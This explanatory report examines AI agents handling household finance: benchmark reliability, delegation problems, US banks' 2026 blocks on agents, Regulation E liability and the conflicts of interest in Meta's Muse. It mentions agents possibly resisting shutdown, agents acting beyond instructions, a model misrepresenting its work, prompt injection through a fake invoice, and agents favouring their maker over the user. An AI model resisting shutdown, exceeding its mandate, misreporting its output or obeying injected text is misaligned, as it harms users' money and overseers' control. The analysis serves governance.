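# Governing superhumanly capable AI agents in personal and financial life

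## What these agents are and why governing them may get harder

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little human involvement in each step. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a model it has since replaced, lists everyday uses including filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar.

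Most current agents consist of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with extra software around it. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) sorts that software by what it adds. Planning routines break a large task into smaller ones. External storage gives the model a memory. Tools connect it to search engines, websites and other programs, and with a user's credentials they let it carry out a financial transaction. The added risk comes from the tools. In Kolt's example, an agent can run an online phishing campaign rather than just explain how to, as a chatbot could.

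A personal agent is an AI agent that acts for one person across that person's accounts and services. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics; a lawyer's principal, for example, is the client. A mandate is the permission a principal gives an agent, covering what it may do, up to what amount and until when. "Pay the electricity bill each month, up to £200, until the end of the year" is a tight mandate. "Sort out my finances" is also a mandate, but it leaves nearly everything open. These terms do not determine an agent's legal status. The standard US restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

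### What agents can do as of December 2026

The best agents can now carry out long technical projects. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes one in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop.

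AI systems have also improved quickly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, from architecture to data analysis, and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

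Models do worse on other tests of real work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks drawn from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, published a harder test called GDPx on 2 November, shortly before Fable 5.2 came out. Its finance tasks give a model a mock private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. The best model completed 12% of the work across all fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law (Under30CEO, *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, 2026).

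Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, attribute this spread to how people build benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models towards the test. Real jobs also require the worker to find out what matters before starting. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the gap between forecasts and real-world performance is widening. The dispute is about the pace of progress, and the jump on the Remote Labor Index is evidence against a plateau. For household money, though, consistency may matter more than peak ability. According to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and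 reports correctly on all five attempts. An analyst might welcome a first draft of that quality, but the rate is low for anything that moves money without review.

### The near-term problems

The first problem is that agents make ordinary mistakes. *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (UA.News, 2026) reports results from ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks built by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, the AI platform Hugging Face and other organisations. The tasks had emails, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts mixed in. Even the best performer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs for fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, the systems recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. The researchers did not test the agents inside the companies' own consumer products, so households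 might see better or worse results.

Agents in the same benchmark also made privacy errors, failing in 18.6% of attempts at one task to spot and conceal a confidential token for a bank upload. The fullest account of fraud and bias is *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that Sheldon Mills led for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator. Mills expects faked voices and faces, invented identities and personalised deception to make fraud cheaper and harder to spot. Mills also warns that tailoring products closely to individuals could introduce bias and prices that nobody outside the firm can explain.

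These problems are serious but of a familiar kind. A careful person who reads the agent's work can catch a duplicate payment and tell the agent to stop. Two developments would weaken that safeguard.

### A capability gap, and dependence

Oversight means checking what an agent does and being able to correct or stop it. A capability gap, here the difference in ability between an agent and the people overseeing it, makes the agent's actions harder to check. Dependence makes it harder to stop the agent, because once it runs enough of a household's or a bank's affairs, switching it off would disrupt them, even if someone can see that it is going wrong.

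Superhuman capability and dependence on an agent can occur separately. Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, going beyond what the people checking it had managed (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Yet no household's finances depend on the result, and a physicist who distrusts the model can stop using it and lose only time. A hypothetical household, by contrast, might have an agent that has paid every bill for two years. The agent is no cleverer than a careful adult and, on the ShellBench figures, probably less reliable. But only its records show which supplier takes money on which day, which direct debit replaced which, and which refund is still outstanding. Its owners can understand any single payment, but they cannot switch the agent off on a Friday without risking a missed mortgage payment on the Monday.

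The measurements above suggest that people will come to depend on agents in personal finance before agents surpass human ability, though this is a judgement and could be wrong. People rely on tools that are convenient and mostly right, even when those tools are no better than they are. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, and that the number of agents could soon approach 2 billion at the upper bound, assuming they run on cheap models. Financial firms are at an earlier stage. In an industry survey that Mills cites, more than half of firms are piloting or deploying agents, mostly in limited roles under human supervision.

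A capability gap can also exist between two agents that bargain with each other, and the weaker agent's principal may then pay a higher price without noticing.

The combination worries people most, and the worry dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* about machines whose action is too fast and irrevocable for people to step in before it is complete. He argued that people using such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

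### Kolt's analysis: old problems of delegation

Two bodies of thought deal with what goes wrong when people delegate work to others. Economists study principal-agent problems, which arise when an agent's behaviour departs from the principal's goals. Lawyers have the common law of agency, the rules that courts developed on what an agent owes a principal. Kolt uses both to analyse AI agents, without arguing that agency law already binds software, and identifies three main problems.

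Information asymmetry means that the agent has information the principal lacks. An employer cannot be sure what a job candidate can do before hiring them, or how well they did the work afterwards. Users of AI agents face both problems. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) gives an example from the Remote Labor Index. Asked for an architectural design, GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have had no reason to complain. The law requires human agents to pass on facts that they know the principal would want. This duty is hard to apply to AI agents because, as Kolt points out, nobody can yet say reliably what an AI agent "knows".

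Discretionary authority is an agent's freedom to decide how to carry out its instructions. Kolt borrows a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platform to use, what to sell, whom to sell to or which marketing methods are acceptable. An agent that pursues profit, the measurable part of the goal, may sacrifice things the principal cared about but forgot to mention. Developers could build agents that treat their principal's goals as uncertain and ask before acting. This helps, but each question uses some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

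Loyalty is an agent's duty to put its principal's interests ahead of those of its maker or anyone else. The common law forbids human agents from profiting from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's confidential information for other purposes. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and an agent with no interests of its own could still feed a user's private information into advertising or the training of new models. The maker would have the conflict of interest, and the user might never learn of it.

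Kolt adds a complication that makes the other three worse. Agents can appoint subagents, as Fable 5.2 did a thousand times for its operating system, and the human at the top may know even less about a subagent than about the agent that created it.

### Why the usual remedies may fail

Commissions and fines are standard ways to deter a human agent from being disloyal or lazy, and they work because people want money. AI agents do not want money by default, so a bonus would not change their behavior. Developers could perhaps build an agent that values its own funds, but that would create the conflict of interest the bonus was meant to prevent. Kolt also observes that much of the harm from AI agents comes from incompetence, which incentives often fail to address. The ShellBench results support this, since no reward would help an agent that cannot tell a reminder from a second bill. The argument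 is convincing for rewards and penalties aimed at the agent, but it does not apply to those aimed at the companies that build and deploy agents. Kolt's own proposals include making such companies liable.

Agents may also be hard to monitor. An agent may take thousands of actions while its principal reads one email, and some of those actions may be so unintuitive that a person reading the record cannot tell whether they were sensible. Asking people to supervise systems built to outperform them is also close to a contradiction. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor, and trusting them could make a failure spread further.

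Kolt concedes, however, that software has some advantages over a human employee. It can log everything it does. Developers can read the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it acts, although that text does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Researchers can also run experiments on an agent that they could not run on a person.

Logs have limits of their own, which Henry Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, examines for banks. In an experiment with credit data, a routine update to a model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who has only the updated model cannot reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation does not account for it. Han calls the shortfall the Verifiability Gap and defines it, in simplified notation, as

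G = max(0, R − V)

where R is the amount of verification that a decision requires and V is the amount that the surviving evidence can supply. R rises with the authority the bank has handed over. An agent that summarises a loan file needs little verification, because a person still decides. The same agent, running on the same model, needs far more once it can refuse the loan. V can fall while the bank does nothing, because the outside company that supplies the model may change it. The formula is a way of organising the problem more than a measuring instrument, since neither quantity has a natural unit. It does show why a bank cannot approve an agent once and consider the matter closed.

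The last remedy is enforcement through dismissal, legal penalties or damage to reputation. Fines, prison sentences and a bad reputation would not deter an agent that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. Kolt gives two reasons why dismissal, which means shutting the agent down, may also fail. Shutting down an agent in a high-stakes role could cause large economic losses because people depend on it. A sufficiently capable agent might also resist being shut down, which is the most extreme form of the capability gap.

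Kolt argues mainly from legal and economic reasoning, cites experiments by others in support, and qualifies the claims about remedies with "might". The point about dismissal depends least on assumptions about future technology, because banks already know what it costs to replace an ordinary computer system that everything else relies on.

### Five roles for the human

How exposed a household is to all this depends heavily on what its members still do themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) describes five roles that a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Mills adopts these roles for finance as an "autonomy spectrum".

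As an operator, a woman pays her own bills and asks the agent for help when she wants it, perhaps to explain why the gas bill has gone up. The main risk is a wrong explanation. As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent, which lists the bills and due dates while she deals with the disputed phone bill. Either can pick up a task from the other, and she can change the agent's entries or take over whenever she likes.

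In the consultant role, the agent leads and the woman advises it, though the term can confuse because a consultant is usually the hired adviser. The agent draws up the month's payment plan and asks whether she would rather pay the insurance in one sum or in instalments. She can comment and ask for changes, but she may no longer be able to edit the plan directly. Mills sees a risk at this stage that people will rely too much on the agent and challenge it too little, since a person who only answers the agent's questions tends to accept their framing.

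As an approver, she sees each payment when it is ready to go and taps to authorise it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of this role. After forty correct payments, few people will read the forty-first, and if it is a duplicate, her tap still authorises it.

As an observer, she sets the mandate in advance, such as known suppliers only and no more than £300 a bill, and the agent pays everything within it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, she can read the activity log afterwards, but her only way to intervene is an emergency off switch. If a payment goes wrong, questions of consent and redress are harder to settle because she never decided on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Eight days of round-the-clock programming make that judgement look dated for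 software, though Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can require a very able agent to consult its user before every action, or let a limited one run unattended on a simple task. A household's place on this spectrum therefore does not depend on capability alone, and the same household could be an observer when its agent pays the electricity bill and an approver for any payment to someone new. Mills expects retail finance to develop in roughly this way, with more automation for routine, reversible actions and stronger controls where the sums are large.

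## US banks and personal agents, October 2026

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks said they were blocking AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Customers had chosen most of these agents, given them their usernames and passwords, and asked them for help with money, but the banks had not agreed to this. The dispute that followed was about who pays for such an agent's mistakes and whether a bank may block an agent its customer has chosen.

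### How the dispute unfolded

The trigger seems to have been Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched a few weeks earlier. According to a legal briefing in the National Law Review, the banks worried that customers would give such assistants their passwords and tell them to manage the household's cash.

JPMorgan Chase spoke first, on 13 October, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agents", according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. He named Muse and another assistant, Instinct. JPMorgan's customers can still share their balances through open banking, which gives outside services account data through a controlled connection instead of a shared password, but they cannot use it to pay bills or move money.

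The next day Brian Moynihan, who runs Bank of America, said his bank was working with AI companies to make sure a human authorises any money leaving an account. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* adds that the bank was limiting agents' access while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorise.

Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab followed on 16 October. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, but it allows some read-only access to account data. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was blocking agents, including Muse, ten to twenty times a week. The National Law Review reports that those agents were trying to move clients' money, whereas Gulf News reports that they were trying to log in. Schwab is also building a connection that would let outside AI tools look up balances and do research. It would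 use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to other software. The protocol does not make a connection read-only, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out, so Schwab would have to set that limit itself.

Wells Fargo instead lets customers use AI agents at their own risk, under Section 15 of its new online access agreement, in effect since 24 November. The bank treats every transaction an agent starts as one the customer authorised, accepts no duty to monitor agents, and may cut off their access at any time. JPMorgan is adding a similar term in addition to its block. From 1 January 2027, a Chase customer who gives an agent access authorises everything that agent does.

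The story became widely known on 22 October, after most of these announcements, when Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that major banks were finding unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Unnamed sources told her that some agents had tried to do things their users did not appear to have asked for. They said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents too. Reuters confirmed the blocks the same day, citing two people familiar with the matter.

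### What had actually gone wrong

Most of the cases Axios described involved customers willingly sharing their passwords, which broke the banks' terms because these generally require people to log in themselves. In the more worrying cases, agents contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. Madison Mills later gave CBS News the example of an agent that rang a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. She also said that the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts and were largely doing what their users had asked.

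Nobody has confirmed that a customer lost money. Axios did not say how many accounts were involved, and Axios alone reported that agents went beyond their instructions. Reuters confirmed only the blocking. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, said most of the reported activity looked like customers sharing their credentials, which might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack.

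The word "unauthorised" causes part of the confusion. A bank may use it for an agent that the bank never approved, while a customer thinks of theft. A banking source told Reuters that activity is not automatically unauthorised if the account holder shared the login voluntarily.

The reports of agents acting alone also warrant some caution, because a bank sees the transfer or phone call but not what the customer told the agent. Unless the customer complains, the bank can only guess that an action went beyond the instructions. The fear is still reasonable, because an agent with a bank password could make the kind of duplicate payment that agents only recommended in the ShellBench tests.

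### Why the bank cannot tell who is there

A password shows only that whoever entered it knows it, not who they are or whether the customer gave them permission. The customer, an agent the customer has asked to pay a bill, and a thief who phished the password can therefore look the same to a bank. All three have the same powers once logged in. The agent has no spending limit of its own, and the bank's records do not list its actions separately from the customer's.

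Banks also look at other clues, such as the device and the internet address. These help detect a thief on an unfamiliar computer, but are much less useful for detecting an agent running on the customer's own phone. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* cites one expert who had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his. The codes that banks send as a second check have a similar weakness, because customers can give them to their agents.

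Banks do detect some agents. Schwab has counted the agents it blocked, and a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block agents using customers' credentials. Some agents probably leave traces that a bank can learn to spot, but any count of blocked attempts covers only the agents that the bank noticed. Recognising software is also easier than knowing who is directing it. One bank executive told Madison Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to tell whether a user had authorised an agent or it had got into the account on its own.

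Another expert in the American Banker article said a bank would need to confirm that it is dealing with the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what the agent did. A password gives some evidence of only the first. An open banking connection gives more, since the outside company connects under its own name and the bank can restrict what that company sees, but no connection can establish what the customer intended.

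### An example: "lower my bills"

Suppose a woman gives a personal agent her bank password and tells it, "Lower my bills." She expects it to negotiate with the phone company. Instead, the agent finds that her car insurer charges less if she pays for the year in advance, and it sends the insurer $2,000 from her checking account. Two days later her rent is due, and the account doesn't have enough money to cover it.

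Software run by a company she has a contract with made the payment, perhaps through a subagent. She did not know about it. But the agent logged in with her password, so the bank's records show her username and a normal payment to a genuine insurer. With a read-only connection, the agent could have found the saving but would have had to ask her to make the payment.

It is harder to say what she had permitted, because her instruction, "Lower my bills," set no limit on the amount, the payee or the date. Paying in advance does lower the bill, and she never told the agent to keep enough money for the rent. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives a similar example in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every preference the user selected but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.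 Nobody can list every condition in advance, so disputes like this will keep arising however carefully people write their instructions.

The last step is to decide whose act the payment was. Under the Wells Fargo terms and the coming Chase terms, it was hers. Federal law gives the same answer in this case, but it has exceptions that the bank terms, read literally, lack.

### What Regulation E does with the $2,000

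Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what US consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device" (a card, code or other means of getting into the account), until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

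Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker a card or code along with authority to make transfers is fully liable, until she notifies the bank, for any transfers that exceed that authority. If the same rule covers an AI agent, the woman bears the whole $2,000. Her claim is also weaker because she received a benefit, a year of car insurance. If the agent had sent the money to a worthless bill-cutting service instead, she would have received no benefit, but the rule would still leave her with the loss.

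The result is different if a thief takes the money. Suppose a hacker breaks into the agent company's systems, steals her password and uses it to transfer $1,000 on Tuesday and another $1,000 on Thursday. The CFPB treats transfers like these as unauthorised, even though she had shared the password with the company, because the hacker got it by fraud. The caps in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* then apply. If she learns of the theft on Monday and tells the bank by the end of Wednesday, she can lose at most $50. If she waits until Friday, she can lose up to the next cap of $500, made up of $50 from Tuesday's transfer and $450 from Thursday's. To charge her for Thursday's transfer, the bank must show that a report by Wednesday would have prevented it.

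A customer has 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer after the bank sends the statement showing it. If she takes longer, she can be liable, with no cap, for everything taken between that deadline and her report, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have stopped it. A household that leaves its agent to read the statements could easily miss the deadline.

So the woman who shared her password could lose $2,000 through an agent's poor judgement but only $50 to a burglar. This difference made more sense when the helper was a relative whom she could watch and whose habits she knew than it does when the helper is software she cannot inspect.

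A hijacked agent falls somewhere between these cases. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in an email or web page that an AI model follows as an instruction. A fake invoice could contain a hidden instruction to send $2,000 to a fraudster. The fraudster never had the password, and the woman had given the agent access herself. The bank could argue that the agent was a helper who exceeded its authority. She could reply that a criminal had started the transfer by fraud. Digital Transactions (2026) describes much the same scenario and finds no established framework for dividing the loss between the customer, the agent and the bank.

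Lawyers disagree about how firm even the basic rule is. Goodwin considers it largely settled that the customer, not the bank, is responsible for whoever she gives her credentials to, human or AI. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, says only that the usual limits on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that AI tools could dramatically increase what banks owe under the regulation.

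One argument for Lande's outcome could rest on the word "person". The commentary is about people such as relatives and co-workers, and software is not obviously a person. But the same argument could hurt the customer. An unauthorised transfer has to come from a person other than the consumer, so if the agent is only a tool, a court might treat the payment as the customer's own act. A court might also treat the company running the agent as the person she gave her password to, in which case the exclusion would apply after all. Goodwin's reading seems more likely for an ordinary mistake by an agent the customer willingly gave access to.

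Her protection also depends on how the agent paid. If it had used her credit card, a different law would let her dispute charges for goods or services that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear most of those losses in practice. She would have less protection with a wire transfer, which generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

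### Which bank terms cannot override the law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement in which a consumer waives a right the Act gives her. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* applies this ban to Regulation E's liability caps, so no agreement with her bank can make her liable for more than they allow. Her carelessness cannot raise the caps either, even if she wrote her PIN on her card.

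The Wells Fargo term changes little for the insurance payment. She gave the agent access, so she already bears the loss under Regulation E. But the bank could not validly apply the term to transfers made by a hacker who had stolen her password from the agent's maker, or by a criminal who had tricked her into signing up for a fake agent. The law treats those transfers as unauthorised, and a contract cannot reclassify them.

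The term also cannot cover payments the agent makes after she has withdrawn its permission. Suppose she phones the bank on Monday to say that the agent may no longer make transfers, and on Tuesday the agent sends another $2,000. The exclusion no longer applies, so a clause that treats every agent transaction as authorised should not defeat her claim. The claim could be hard to prove, because the bank's records may not show whether she or the agent made Tuesday's payment. The National Law Review briefing advises banks to record the agent's name and provider when a customer calls to withdraw permission, and to be ready to change her credentials and reset her registered devices. Changing the password is safer for her too, because it shuts the agent out.

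A bank that has disclaimed any duty to monitor agents must still start investigating promptly when a customer reports an error, and it may not send her to the merchant first. By the same logic, it probably could not make her settle the matter with the agent company first.

Courts may have to decide how far these limits reach. Hill (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 on 2 November that some financial services lawyers thought the use of agents could test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

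### The unsettled open banking rule

Open banking is the obvious route to better account access for agents. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires financial institutions to give consumers certain data about their accounts on request. A detailed rule issued by the CFPB in October 2024 would have required banks to share data with "authorized third parties" through dedicated software connections, and barred them from charging for it. One purpose was to end screen scraping, in which a company logs in with the customer's password and copies what is on the page.

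That rule has never taken effect. Bank trade groups sued on the day the CFPB issued it, and a federal court in Kentucky later barred the agency from enforcing it. The first deadline for the largest banks, 1 April 2026, passed without consequence. Under new leadership, the CFPB began reconsidering the rule in August 2025, and a year later it sent a new proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. These reviews usually take up to 90 days, according to Mondaq. The 90 days ended in November, and the CFPB had not published the proposal by early December.

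Much of the argument has been about fees. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported in August that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on charging for access. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) found that experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on how the fees worked. Who counts as a consumer's authorised representative is also undecided, and matters at least as much for personal agents. If the company behind an agent qualifies, its customers would have a much stronger claim to connect the agent to their accounts.

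Section 1033 is about access to data, so even a generous rule would not oblige a bank to make a payment at an outside agent's request. The woman's agent could use that access to find the cheaper insurance, but whether the agent could also pay for it would still depend on the bank.

### Security, deposits and the customer's choice

The banks' security case against agents that log in with a password is strong. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has argued that agents should not yet have access to accounts, because a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty one. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* quotes the institute as saying that models' resistance to such attacks is "not nearly good enough." The institute has an interest in the outcome, but the danger is evident without relying on its word, because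 an agent that reads a customer's email will read messages from criminals, and a password gives it access to everything in the account.

Banks also have money at stake. An agent could move idle cash from accounts that pay almost nothing to better ones, and banks would lose cheap deposits. Several banks are building their own agents, and Schwab has launched an assistant named Charley. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*, Wurster said Schwab blocked outside agents because it wanted control over "authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security concern, but controlling the experience also helps a firm that wants customers to use its own assistant. Wurster added that few clients were trying to use agents this way, so the present threat to both security and the banks' business looks small.

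The restrictions do not show which motive matters more, because read-only access both protects customers from bad payments and keeps their deposits where they are. Banks' behaviour once agents have a safer way to pay would be better evidence. A bank worried mainly about security could let an outside agent pay known billers up to a small limit, and would hold its own agent to the same rules. A bank that still refused to let outside agents make payments, while its own agent moved money freely, would be hard to defend on security grounds. Bank of America's plan to have a human authorise each payment out of an account fits the security explanation better, since a customer could in principle approve a transfer to a rival bank.

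Customers have good reasons to want an agent that their bank did not build. A bank's own assistant may be slow to mention that a competitor pays more interest. But under the present rules, customers could have to bear the full cost of an outside agent's mistake, and few of them are likely to know this. For now, blocking password logins while keeping read-only access seems a reasonable compromise. Sacks, who wanted banks to support agents that customers had authorised, reached a similar position. He said that banks wishing to limit access could make it read-only, and that full access with a customer's credentials needed caution. The case for refusing all payments by outside agents will weaken as banks gain ways to identify agents and limit what they can spend.

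Banks have had similar disputes over data companies' access to customer accounts. JPMorgan fought companies such as Plaid over screen scraping, and EMARKETER's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown* describes how Schwab followed Fidelity in restricting companies that logged in with customers' passwords. By then, dedicated connections had made password sharing unnecessary in many cases. These banks do not yet have equivalent connections in general use for agents that move money.

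Other businesses are turning agents away too. Amazon has put up technical blocks against Muse and sent legal demands to Perplexity, an AI company, over the agent in its Comet browser. Delta and Yelp have also shut agents out. The security argument is weaker for shops, because a mistaken order usually costs less than an emptied bank account. Shops also have their own reasons to prefer that people browse their pages themselves. A draft bill would overrule many of these refusals by making online platforms with 50 million or more users open their interfaces to outside agents, according to the software company OvationCXM.

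Federal officials have not said who should pay when an agent makes a transfer it should not have made. At a Senate hearing in November, Senator Ruben Gallego put that question to Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post. She called it "incredibly timely" and took no position. New York may act sooner. On 3 December, *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance* (Hill, 2026) reported that the state's top banking regulator had opened an inquiry into how financial firms use AI agents and what controls they have, and might pursue new consumer safeguards.

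## Meta's Muse and the question of whom an assistant serves

Muse was among the agents that JPMorgan and Schwab turned away in October. The banks could not tell whose wishes an agent was carrying out, and Muse's users have a similar problem. Meta designs Muse, runs it on its own computers and plans to earn money from the purchases Muse makes, so a recommendation could suit Meta better than it suits the user.

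### What Muse does and how Meta plans to profit from it

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain on 24 November. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people message it as they would another person, and it can send emails, book travel, fill in forms, shop and negotiate. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it offers suggestions unprompted. Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, where a separate agent named Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to do on the internet. Muse asks the user before sending an email or making a purchase.

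The assistant becomes more useful as its user shares more. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* describes how it can connect to Google Workspace and Apple Health and look through the recipe videos a person has saved on Instagram. It can also act on details the user mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions. Meta may use people's queries by default, though they can turn this off. The company promises not to share conversations, or anything else on the virtual machine, with its advertising systems, but it told Engadget that shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the ads people see.

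Most users pay nothing. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier users and says Muse carries no advertising. Meta expects to earn more from shopping. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would profit over time "by taking a small fee from transactions". According to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026), he told investors a month later that businesses would pay that fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American who uses its apps, and according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more.

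These plans give Meta a reason to care which shop gets an order. Nobody has shown that Muse favours sellers who pay. Any company that offered a free shopping assistant on these terms would have the same incentive.

### The loyalty problem

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a simple example of a disloyal assistant. A user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

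This problem is harder to notice than an ordinary mistake because the receipt for the $450 purchase looks fine. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, which anyone could spot on the receipt. Developers generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The agent in the example followed its instructions and did no apparent harm, and the user lost only the $25 that a loyal agent would have saved.

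A supplier could bring this about without retraining the model. Companies that offer AI systems usually add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with the user's request and that the user does not normally see. Models tend to give these instructions priority. Riedl and Desai point to the rules that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which ranked the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. In one example from those rules, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product. That is reasonable for a shop's assistant, since customers expect a shop to promote its own goods. But a personal agent given the same instruction would serve the seller while the user believed it was serving her.

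Suppliers need some rules that users cannot override, such as a ban on helping with fraud, so always putting the user first would not work either. A loyal agent would need limits on what the supplier's instructions may cover.

Disloyalty need not involve money. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent passes over the cheapest phonograph because another seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, which matches values the agent's developer trained into it. Riedl and Desai consider this disloyal, though some buyers would be pleased, because the agent put those values ahead of the buyer's interest in the lower price.

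### How a supplier could tilt the advice

The most direct way is to change how the agent ranks products. How strong a supplier's financial incentive is to do this depends on how it charges. The table applies four hypothetical charges to Riedl and Desai's example.

| How the supplier earns money | Its income if the user pays $425 | Its income if the user pays $450 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subscription | Same | Same |
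| 2% fee from every seller | $8.50 | $9.00 |
| 2% fee from the dearer seller only | $0 | $9.00 |
| 10% of whatever the user saves below $500 | $7.50 | $5.00 |

Under a uniform fee, the supplier earns only 50 cents more when the user chooses the more expensive offer. It has a much stronger incentive to favor one offer over another when some sellers pay and others do not. Meta has also considered charging when Muse saves people money, according to International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. Such a fee would reward the supplier for the cheaper purchase, but someone has to decide what the user would otherwise have paid. If that amount is the budget she named, the supplier gains when its agent encourages her to name a larger one, and it gains nothing from finding a better-made product at the same price.

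Reuters tested Muse between 9 and 20 November by giving it $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). Muse bought several items, and some arrived by the deadline. When asked for athletic shoes, it set itself a limit of $60 and suggested only Skechers, although Nike and Adidas sell plenty of shoes below that price. It also failed three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, then made a purchase at Sephora instead. Both shops are Meta's partners. Ulta said its security systems had blocked some of the requests, which Meta disputed.

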